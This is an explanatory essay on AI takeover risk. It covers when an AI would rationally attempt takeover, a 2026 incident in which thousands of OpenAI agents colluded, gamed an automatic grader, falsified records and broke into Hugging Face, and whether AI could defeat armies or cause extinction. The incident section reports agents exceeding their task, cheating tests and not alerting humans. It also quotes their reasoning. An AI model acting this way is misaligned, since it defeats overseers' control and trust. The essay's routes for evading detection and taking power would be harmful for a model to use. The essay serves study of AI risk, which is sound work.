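Suppose, on a made-up scale, that a failed takeover is worth 0 to the AI and a successful one is worth 100. Attempting a takeover is then rational if the percentage chance of success is greater than the value the AI places on behaving well plus how strongly it objects to the means, such as lying or killing, measured on the same scale.

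| The AI's situation | Value of behaving well | Cost of the means | Chance of success needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content with its work, with strong scruples | 80 | 15 | Over 95% |
| Content with its work, no scruples | 80 | 0 | Over 80% |
| Frustrated by its limits, no scruples | 20 | 0 | Over 20% |
| Expects people to replace it soon anyway | 2 | 0 | Over 2% |

Every system in the table would gain from a takeover, so instrumental convergence holds for all of them, but they differ enormously in what they would do. The table also shows why safety does not have to depend on giving an AI perfect values. People can change both its motives and its options, just as they teach children that stealing is wrong and also lock their doors.

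The classic argument for takeover covers a special case, in which an AI is so far ahead that it could win easily and by many different routes. Such an AI would be nearly certain to succeed, and it could probably find a route that its scruples don't rule out, so even a slight preference for taking over would be enough. Carlsmith finds such an advantage "disturbingly plausible" if AI improves extremely fast, but far from obvious, because slightly weaker AI systems would already have strengthened people's defences and rival companies might be close behind. He is less optimistic about avoiding a world where people rely on many powerful AI systems to keep one another in check, which would be risky because those systems might all stop cooperating.

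### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Until 2026, most of this debate took place without a large real case to study. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

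OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of these joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

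Roughly 30–40% of the test's target programs were unintentionally impossible to break into in the required way. Agents given these targets looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed an automatic grader would also check how they got the answers, so they spent days on joint projects to fool it. The attack grew out of one of these projects. The investigators found that most of the agents that broke in were trying to learn how the grader worked. An early report in The Decoder had said they were trying to steal solutions.

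The investigators reached this view partly by having an AI sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 expressed an interest in the grader, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping their peers. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the grader for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting closely.

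Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal capacity that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover that would begin inside the AI company. Considerable evidence supports this. The agents started with the mundane goal of passing a test and went on to acquire credentials, outside computing resources and ways to falsify the records of their actions, much as instrumental convergence predicts. By 13 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, though the investigators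 do not know whether they used it.

A more modest interpretation is that the agents were trying to get high scores and did not want control. Nearly all their plans concerned the grader. They often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks but rarely about hiding from people, and the falsified records the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests. Some agents may have just been following other agents. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain settings, and an agent might have taken another's message as an instruction.

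Score-seeking fits the evidence about motive better than a wish for control does. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the argument that AI would seek power never required such a wish. The July agents had an unintended aim that people's rules obstructed, and hundreds of agents broke those rules together to get what they thought they needed. But the evidence does not show an aim that would make lasting control over people worth having.

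Short-term goals are also less reassuring because some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing to gather information for others, though they would never see it used. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," one reasoned. This is the bottom row of the table, where an agent has almost nothing to lose. A group of short-lived agents can evidently keep up a project that outlasts any one of them.

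OpenAI and the investigators agreed the scope of the investigation in advance, and it left out the questions that would best separate the two interpretations: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and that they went on compromising its systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither period. The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say that any removal important to their conclusions is disclosed in the report.

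There was also too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it misled them. However, agents have behaved similarly elsewhere. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had described agents escaping test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

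### Would failed attempts come first?

A *warning shot* is a visible, non-catastrophic AI failure that could prompt people to respond. Whether to expect one before a takeover depends on how well AI systems judge their chances of succeeding.

An AI system that accurately judged its chances of taking over, and had a lot to lose, would behave well until it was likely to win, so its good conduct beforehand would reveal little. Bensinger and colleagues expect this of a superintelligence. They say that behaving well until a chance to take over comes along is such an obvious plan that even unremarkable people can manage it. But a system with equally good judgement might rationally gamble on a 5% chance if it expected to be replaced next month. Of such gambles, 19 in 20 would fail, many of them visibly.

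AI systems may also judge badly. Carlsmith's conditions describe when going rogue makes sense from the AI's point of view, but an AI that overrates its chances might attempt it with no real prospect of success. The July incident shows how such a misjudgment could happen. Hundreds of agents attacked another company because they feared a check by the grader that, as far as the investigators could tell, did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. They could have submitted their answers on the first day and passed. AI systems could make a similar mistake about a government.

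If AI systems misjudge their chances of taking over, warning shots become more likely, since error-prone systems should fail at small attempts before any system succeeds at a large one. But deterrence becomes less reliable, because making a takeover hopeless deters only an AI that knows it is hopeless. An AI that wrongly expects to win might still try, and could kill a great many people even if it fails.

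People would also have to interpret the warning correctly. Bensinger and colleagues point out that the first AI systems to show a dangerous behaviour tend to be bad at it, so some observers decide it is harmless. Developers might then train away the visible cases but leave the underlying tendency in place and harder to detect.

The order in which abilities arrive therefore matters a great deal. If AI systems become ambitious before they can judge their chances well, people will see failures and have some time to act on them. The July agents roughly fit this more hopeful order, since they were ambitious and cooperative but judged their situation poorly. Cotra doubts that the next case will be so easy to see. These agents tried to fool an automatic grader, and if they had tried as hard to fool people, the investigators might have found much less.

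## Whether AI could overcome governments and armies

An AI system with a reason to take power would still need *hard power*, the physical ability to defeat, coerce or deter armies and governments, to keep control against governments' wishes. Text and code are enough to fool an automatic grader, but governments have soldiers and police, and they can cut off the electricity.

*AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, claims that sufficiently advanced AI, if aimed at that goal, could beat the forces of the entire world and leave everyone dead, enslaved or forcibly contained. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026), a former company commander in the American military, thinks this is far harder than many AI safety researchers suppose. An AI would have to seize the weapons that armies already have, build its own, or get armies not to fight,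 he says. He grants that no single obstacle is insurmountable and rests his case on how many there are. But an AI would not have to overcome all of them, since it needs only one of these routes, or some mixture, to work.

### Seizing existing weapons

Most military equipment is hard to hack. The United States has over 2 million troops, roughly 750 bases abroad, thousands of combat aircraft and tanks, hundreds of warships and tens of thousands of vehicles. Steckler points out that most of this equipment sits behind physical security, needs people to operate it and has no internet connection. As one of hundreds of company commanders, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of equipment, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

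Steckler thinks drones are less of an exception than people assume. Pilots fly most of the "AI-enabled" drones now in service, and the AI on board is narrow software for particular jobs, unlike the general-purpose models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. People also have to switch on the small drones and load the large ones onto catapults. An AI therefore couldn't turn the arsenal against its owners until armies had replaced much of it with machines that need no crew.

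Steckler expects a long wait. The US military has sometimes been slow to replace old technology. Some Army cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete, and the system that commands American nuclear weapons used 1970s-era 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

This is good evidence against a seizure of today's forces in the next few years. It is weaker evidence about the 2030s, because it mostly comes from periods when armed forces had no urgent reason to change. Under the pressure of the Second World War, American aircraft production rose from fewer than 6,000 in 1939 to more than 96,000 in 1944. A government that believed its rival was about to field a much better army might move that quickly.

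Crews are also a weaker safeguard when their orders rest on false information. In September 2026 CNN reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI-assisted intelligence report had sent the American military to intercept a Chinese ship. The AI had made up the claim that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026), a polemic that draws on CNN's account, adds that planes were already in the air when human intelligence caught the mistake. People in crewed aircraft had set off to confront a nuclear power because of an AI's error, although the AI was not trying to deceive anyone. A system that lied on purpose could exploit the same weakness, but it would have to get past the human checks that worked this time and people who remembered the earlier scare.

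### Would armies come to depend on AI?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, expects governments to give AI the means to take over. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, defenders will need AI if it finds software flaws faster than people can fix them. Auditors will need it against AI-assisted fraud, and armies will need it against other armies run by AI. Each country would adopt it because its rivals had, until every military depended on it entirely. The American and Chinese systems might then cooperate against both governments, even if their unintended aims differed.

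A very fast intelligence explosion would make this worse. The leading AI companies are now within a few months of one another, but if AI sped up research enormously, a lead of a few months would become a large gap in ability. The leader's AI might then be the only one good enough to guard against its own misuse or misbehavior, so the police and the military would all rely on one supplier. If the company had secretly trained the system to obey its chief executive, Cotra says, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the government. Her worry about a single company doesn't require misaligned AI, but for AI to end up in control, the system would have to be loyal to itself or other AIs rather than to the executive.

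An army depends on AI if it could not fight acceptably with the system switched off and could not return to its old way of working in time. The evidence from 2026 shows that armies use AI a great deal but do not depend on it much.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. Steckler's cavalry example suggests that this could make autonomous weapons harder to remove. Horses stayed in use partly because an established branch of the army had an interest in them, and autonomous weapons would now have such a branch, with its own officers and budget. The bureaucratic inertia that slows a technology's arrival also slows its removal. But creating the command does not itself retire crewed tanks or hand its commander's decisions to AI. The plan therefore supports Cotra's claim about the direction in which armies are moving, but gives little evidence about whether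 they will complete that move.

AI has spread faster in military headquarters than in weapons. In Operation Epic Fury, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) conclude in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that AI is now central to American warfighting. Richards and Arrington (2026) describe in *The Machine Staff* an AI system used at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 to build courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. Steckler's remark about narrow AI holds for drones, but Claude is a general-purpose model. The military can also install software in a headquarters without replacing any ships.

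Even there, adoption is patchy. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, writes that if a revolution is coming in the automation of office work, nobody would know it at the Pentagon. And AI has not made war easy to win. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed again in the war on Iran, despite AI's help. If AI adds little to an army's strength, the army can afford to do without it, which weakens the pressure that Cotra describes. (The AI in that war was nowhere near superhuman, so the pressure may still grow.)

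Some officers and scholars want armies to go further. In *Beyond Belief*, an essay for the US Army War College, Hill and Gerras (2024) called for military AI that makes lethal decisions by itself. They argued that moral objections have mostly failed to keep terrible weapons out of war. The introduction to Jacobin's interview with Robert Sparrow, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), describes AI as already directing weapons with minimal human oversight. This description and Steckler's account could both be true, because choosing a target and flying the aircraft are separate jobs, and AI may do much of the first while a pilot does the second.

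Steckler's argument allows armies to use AI, provided they keep enough people, crewed equipment and manual skill to defeat whatever they have automated. That seems feasible as long as forces with people in them can still compete with AI-run ones. If AI-run forces become so much faster that a human-run reserve is useless against them, keeping one would not help. No country has yet fought a largely AI-run army, so neither Steckler nor Cotra can point to a case that settles this.

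### Building a separate arsenal

An AI that could not get an army's weapons might make its own, in factories that it built, took over or persuaded people to run. At present, it would depend on people at every stage. Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, says today's systems need humans around the clock for electricity, hardware and maintenance, so anyone unhappy with an AI can turn it off. Gyges would start to worry about an AI that could get its own power, parts and guarded buildings, but thinks nobody is close to making one.

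The researcher Carl Shulman and Ryan Greenblatt, another of the Hugging Face investigators, expect people to build this kind of industry for profit. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman said car factories could switch to making robots, much as they switched to making weapons in the Second World War. The world produces about 90 million vehicles a year. At one and a half tonnes each, they weigh as much as 1.8 billion robots of 75 kilograms, though weight is a crude guide because a robot's hand is much harder to make than a car door. The robots could then help build more factories and more robots. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, Greenblatt described AI systems that behave well during this expansion and turn on people only when the automated industry and the robot forces are big enough.

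Slow military procurement is less of an obstacle to this plan, because much of the work happens in the civilian economy. The plan's speed then depends on how soon robots can do what factory workers, miners and electricians do. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate on this between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. They discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI with enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to keep growing even if every human died. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a less than 10% chance that it will exist within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never will.

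Lee has learned to expect delays from years of writing about robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose delivery robots worked well and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere, but they still aren't. He thinks humanoid robots have two deeper problems. Their hands lack the touch and precision of human hands, and the robots wear out too quickly. A human body can work for decades, but a robot that has to go back to the factory every week is no use to most businesses. Cotra suspects that robots' bodies are adequate and that the main problem is the AI controlling them. If she is right, robots could become useful quickly as AI improves, much as self-driving cars did once their software was good enough. Lee sees self-driving cars as a reason to expect delays, because Waymo's already work but will still take years to replace most taxis.

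The forty-year gap between Cotra's and Lee's forecasts comes mostly from when they expect robot production to start doubling every year, which is when someone makes a robot cheap, durable and skilful enough to be worth producing in such numbers. The number of robots each has in mind explains little of the gap. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year, a figure Cotra uses, and double their output every year. After ten years they will have made about 10 million. Cotra thinks a reasonably large population of AIs would need millions of bodies, so this pace roughly fits her forecast. Lee has 100 million to a billion robots in mind, which would take another three to seven years.

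Peters reports in *Roboter auf der Erde bauen, dann das Weltall erobern* (2026) that Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up, wants to sell humanoid robots to armies as well as civilians. One of its founders said it would be able to build up to 5,000 a month before the end of 2026, and it plans a plant for up to 50,000 a month from 2027. These figures are announced capacity, and they don't show whether the robots work or how often they break down.

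AI also would not need to be self-sufficient to take over. If it controlled governments, it could have people do the work that robots could not, much as human rulers rely on others to grow their food. Lee accepts that, a decade or more before robots could replace people, AI could in principle run a society whose members wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse. They could not all live in one place, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs workers there. Cotra guesses that sustaining AI today takes tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to track how quickly that number falls. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of volunteers or captives would be enough.

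Until then, an AI that openly turned against humanity would be vulnerable. It would be most exposed to outside attack while it was still building its robotic infrastructure, according to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. Governments could also freeze its money and blockade its territory. These threats explain why the AI waits in Greenblatt's version, since governments would not blockade a profitable robot factory until they suspected something was wrong with it.

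Cotra raises two faster possibilities. Superintelligent systems might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves, which would make robots unnecessary. Lee thinks that could take decades. Alternatively, a leading company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military. Both possibilities depend on how far intelligence can substitute for experiments.

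### How much depends on the date

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on how AI goes wrong, then cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. He takes *AI 2027* as his example. His two main objections are that hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated global attack undetected. He thinks such scenarios treat the physical world as if it were a computer that a clever enough intruder could hack.

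The objection about materials is strong against *AI 2027* itself. In that scenario, factories are making a million robots a month by 2028. To reach that rate from 10,000 a year by the end of 2028, output would have to double about every ten weeks. American aircraft production in the Second World War, backed by a whole economy, doubled about every 15 months. A higher starting base and superhuman engineers would help, but the factories would still need a supply of steel, motors and machine tools.

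That objection is much weaker if the deadline is later. A supply chain that nobody can build in four years may be ordinary after twenty, as Lee's own forecast allows. Kaveh's "probably ever" therefore has to rest mainly on detection, which does not depend on the date in the same way. The chance of detection depends on how much the AI has to keep secret. In *AI 2027*, both governments have asked for the factories, so the AI has to hide only its intentions for them, which can't be detected the way physical goods and shipments can.

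Kaveh's point holds better for the attack itself. Someone would have to make whatever the AI used and position it in many countries before anybody noticed. Extra years would help an AI prepare, but they would also give investigators more time to find something. Detection would fail most easily if investigators relied on AI to do the watching. It would then depend again on Cotra's question of whether governments keep some way of checking AI systems without relying on those same systems.

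### Persuading armies not to fight

An AI might not have to defeat armies if it could keep them from fighting. Steckler describes an AI that threatens, extorts or cajoles leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, and notes that the forces would then have to obey. An AI could also make resistance seem too risky by controlling something as dangerous as America's nuclear arsenal, but it would first have to seize the weapons. RAND's researchers thought existing safeguards prevent AI from causing nuclear use, though ABC News reports that they saw unauthorised access to the command systems as one way this could change.

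Persuasion needs no weapons, and an AI could try it secretly or openly. Secrecy would limit its influence. For example, a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views on a policy might rarely get the chance, because few ordinary requests might involve that topic, and it could not argue very hard if it wanted to go unnoticed.

The AI in *AI 2027* avoids both problems because it advises officials openly. An open adviser can make its whole case and may have a long record of being right. But officials can argue back, ask other people and consult a rival company's AI. Surrendering is also a far bigger step than changing an opinion. A general who tells an army to stand down risks a court martial, and thousands of officers below must decide whether to comply. Threats might work better than arguments on some of them, but anyone the AI threatens could report it.

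An AI would more plausibly use persuasion earlier and more modestly, to get factories, contracts and access. For that, it would need to convince a few people to approve things that already looked sensible, as lobbyists do every day.

### Losing control without a seizure

In all of these routes, AI takes something that people want to keep. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could also lose control without any AI trying to seize it. People would hand over one function after another, each time for a good reason, until they no longer decided what happened to them.

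Institutions serve people now partly because of elections and laws, and partly because they cannot function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence keeps institutions roughly in line with human interests even where formal controls are weak. A ruler who must tax people's wages has some reason to keep them productive, and one who relies on soldiers must worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd.

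AI would weaken this need as it replaced human work. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies could come to resemble a state that depends on oil revenue, where rulers can often neglect their citizens. Formal controls would remain, but changes in one area would weaken the controls in another. As wealth moved to automated firms, those firms would gain influence over lawmakers, and AI-made media could shape what voters asked for. People might still vote and shop, but their choices would have less and less effect.

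Gradual disempowerment doesn't require misaligned AI in the usual sense, since it could happen even if each system did exactly what its owner asked. It could therefore happen even if no AI had ambitions of its own or could beat an army. Whether to call the result a takeover depends partly on the definition, because people would have agreed to every step without choosing the outcome. It also differs from a deliberate handover, in which people understand that they are giving up power for good.

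One objection is that people can take these functions back. They own the companies, write the laws, and would presumably notice if their lives got worse. Governments have broken up monopolies and nationalised railways, and a gradual loss leaves many more chances to act than a coup does. If the AI systems are obedient, they will also help people take the functions back when asked.

Competition would make it harder to stop relying on AI. A company that brought back human managers would lose business to those that kept AI, and a country that took AI out of its army would worry about neighbours that hadn't. They might all prefer to reverse course together, but none would be willing to go first. Countries sometimes solve such problems by treaty or law, but by then the firms that benefited from automation would be richer and more influential.

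Skills are the other difficulty. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know is not written down. Lee raises this as a problem for an AI trying to operate without people, but people trying to stop relying on AI would face it too. After a generation of automated hospitals or power grids, there might be nobody left who knows how to run them by hand.

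People can sometimes recover a skill in time. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites had made it seem pointless, and brought it back in 2015, partly because of worries about cyberattacks. That was one course, and there were still people who could teach it. Keeping a human-run version of much of a modern economy would cost far more, and rivals without one would save that money.

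## Whether a takeover would mean extinction

Taking control of a country rarely requires killing everyone in it. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The Existential Risk Observatory uses this example in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* to show how few deaths a takeover might need. The survivors' fate depends on what the new ruler wants from them. Human conquerors usually want workers and taxpayers, but an AI with its own robots and power plants might need neither.

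Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI takeover would mean extinction. Their main reasons, given in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5*, are that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. Ryan Greenblatt finds near-certain extinction implausible. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance that everyone would.

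### Why an AI in control might kill people

An AI might kill people because they threaten it. This is most likely during the takeover itself, since a weaker AI would be less sure of winning without mass killing. Greenblatt adds that failed attempts along the way could also kill many people. MIRI worries that even after a successful takeover, people might build a rival superintelligence. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that getting rid of people would be easier than watching them forever.

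In the discussion of Soares's essay, Paul Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from people using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant adds that several AI guards for each person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive. This seems right for an AI that already runs the world's chip factories and data centres, because nobody could build a rival without them, but it is much less reassuring about an AI that has only just taken over.

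People also use things that an AI could put to other purposes. Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject is that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares mentions the energy stored in plants and animals, and the sun. If machines surrounded the sun to capture its light, the Earth would freeze.

Soares says an AI that was completely indifferent to people could take both the asteroids and the Earth, even though the Earth is a tiny part of the universe and the AI could go elsewhere. The size of the universe protects people only if the AI has some reason, however small, to leave them alone.

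Industrial growth could kill people even if the AI had no use for anything of theirs. Greenblatt considers this the likeliest cause of extinction and mentions boiling oceans, which sounds fanciful until one does the arithmetic. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, the waste heat would match the sunlight in about 13 years, and the average temperature would rise by tens of degrees. (The energy would have to come from fusion or from space, since solar panels on the ground mostly redirect sunlight that the Earth would absorb anyway.)

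An AI could avoid this by moving its industry off the planet, growing a little more slowly or keeping people in shelters. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. During any delay, some distant galaxies would move out of reach because the universe is expanding. If everything now within reach were lost at a steady rate over ten billion years, a one-year delay would lose one part in ten billion. Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would reduce the resources the AI could eventually use by well under a billionth.

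Competition between AI systems could mean that each would give up much more by sparing humans. A head start of a few days hardly affects their total gains, but it might decide which system gets most of them. Christiano thinks such a conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, a very fast intelligence explosion would make a takeover easier but would also remove one of the main reasons for the winner to hurry.

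### Why it might spare them

If sparing people would take so few resources, an AI would only have to care about them a little to do it. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on the environment and on helping strangers, and some would spend that much to honour gods they don't believe in. He expects AI systems to have similarly messy preferences, so he doubts anyone can be confident that they would care nothing for the civilisation that made them.

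A tiny fraction of the reachable universe could still be a lot, though, since even a billionth of it might be a whole galaxy. An AI that valued its last galaxy as much as its first would give one up only if it valued humanity's survival more than a galaxy. Caring slightly about humanity would be enough only if extra resources mattered less to the AI the more it had, as the price of a coffee matters less to a billionaire. Even then, Greenblatt notes, the AI might be impatient, or might never act on such a low priority, much as human organisations often neglect their smallest priorities.

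Yudkowsky and Soares reply differently in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to their book. They argue that an AI would have to care about people in exactly the right way for the outcome to be good. Just as people who want to preserve nature might still remove its cruellest parasites, an AI that wanted to preserve people might edit them to suit its other tastes. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world. It might digitise everyone's brain and leave the copies in a simulation, where the first to master the environment would rule the rest for ever. They do not predict any of these outcomes, but use them to argue that very few ways of caring about people a little lead anywhere good.

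Most of these examples leave somebody alive in some form, so they are better evidence that slight regard might not secure a good life than that everyone would die. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he counts replacing people with an optimised imitation as killing them. Greenblatt also defines death broadly, and includes changing people into someone very different without their informed consent. The two therefore disagree mainly about what an AI would do, and only a little about what counts as death.

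Trade would protect people more reliably than kindness if they had something to sell. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Suppose an AI can make 100 chips or 100 meals in an hour, and a person can make 1 chip or 10 meals. To make a meal, the AI gives up one chip, while the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. If the AI buys meals from the person at half a chip each, both gain.

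But the law of comparative advantage compares trading with leaving each other alone. A participant in *Comparative advantage and AI* notes that the stronger party could, consistent with the law, do even better by killing the weaker one and taking its property. If the AI could make more by covering the person's farm in solar panels than by buying the meals, it would have a reason to take the farm. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the law never guaranteed that horses would stay out of the glue factory once cars arrived. European colonists traded with Native Americans for furs and also took their land.

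An AI might still need people for a while, as workers until it had enough robots or, as Greenblatt suggests, as allies until its power was complete. Neither reason for sparing people would last. Greenblatt and Christiano also consider much stranger reasons. Aliens might reward the AI for having kept people alive, or the AI might suspect that its victory was a simulation built to see how it would behave. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. There is no evidence about any of these possibilities, and relying on them would be rash.

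### Which guess matters most

Greenblatt describes the estimate as low-effort and very speculative, but it shows how the considerations fit together. It starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to keep people alive and an 80% chance that a slight reason is enough. The product is about 70%. Greenblatt then adjusts for AI systems that care a lot about people or don't want to expand quickly, and adds the other causes of death.

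| Cause, given a takeover | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance that everyone dies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| An AI that wants people dead or drastically altered | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | Not estimated, but it kills about 25% of people on average | 5% |

Together these come to roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, so the expected death toll is around half of humanity.

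The result depends mostly on the 85% chance that an AI would care even a little. One reader of Greenblatt's notes could not go above 10–15%. At 15%, the chance that slight regard saves people falls from about 70% to 12%, which moves the result most of the way to Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Nobody has a good way to measure this number. Today's chatbots usually act kindly, but Yudkowsky and Soares say this is little evidence of what a superintelligence would do once it could reshape the world.

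### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report published in May 2025, leaves motives aside and examines whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American that a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They worked out what it would take for nuclear war, disease and climate change to each leave no survivors.

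Nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. It could not target everyone directly, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

Disease came closer to causing extinction. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The RAND team thought a combination of germs could probably kill close to 100%, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The team could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk and did not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

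The climate scenario was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Ordinary carbon emissions would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report called this "a true extinction threat", although the researchers were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

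In all three scenarios, the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, get people to help it without their discovering the plan, and keep running after humans were gone. Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had raised similar doubts about logistics. The tournament counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes that need nothing from the rest of civilisation. Another argued that an AI at war with governments would have no more reason to exterminate remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons.

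These are good arguments about an attack on a world that people still run, but they are much weaker after a takeover. As the Existential Risk Observatory points out, an AI already in control would not need to hide its plans or finish quickly. It could also cause extinction without aiming to, for example if its industry overheated the planet. Living somewhere remote, which might save a tribe from an epidemic, would not protect anyone from that, and RAND did not study the possibility. Two of RAND's four conditions would still matter. The AI would need control of physical systems, which a takeover provides, and the ability to manage without people, which Cotra and Lee expect at very different dates.

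RAND also looked mainly at one method at a time. It acknowledges that an attacker could combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons on places that had survived an epidemic, and that a much smaller population might not survive the next natural disaster. The Observatory objects that a superintelligence need not limit itself to methods that three researchers thought of. The objection is fair, but it does not show that a better method exists. The study did not estimate the probability of extinction, so it cannot be used to argue that the risk is, say, 1% rather than 20%.

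### Most people or everyone

An estimate can change severalfold depending on whether it covers the death of most people or of everyone. If someone gives a 20% chance of an AI takeover, Greenblatt's figures imply a 5% overall chance that everyone dies because of one, and an expected death toll of about 10% of humanity. A journalist could accurately report this person's view of "AI risk" as either 20% or 5%.

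Estimates of the chance that AI kills most people and the chance that it kills everyone can be fairly close. A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay gave a 50% chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-in-three chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. Together these imply a 33% chance of extinction after a takeover, though the same person later lowered both estimates. The tournament's superforecasters saw a wider gap between mass death and extinction. They thought AI was over five times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 as to cause extinction.

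Geoffrey Hinton's statements show how this can confuse readers. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%. In April 2024 he said the risk of "the existential threat" was more than 50%. Existential threats include more than extinction, which may explain part of the difference. But he gave no date for the second estimate, and he may also have been more cautious when imagining himself as a government adviser.

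After most disasters, a few survivors would be far better than none, because they could rebuild. After an AI takeover, they could do so only if the AI let them. Their survival would still matter a great deal to them, but it would not restore humanity's control over its future.

### Would survival without power be a catastrophe?

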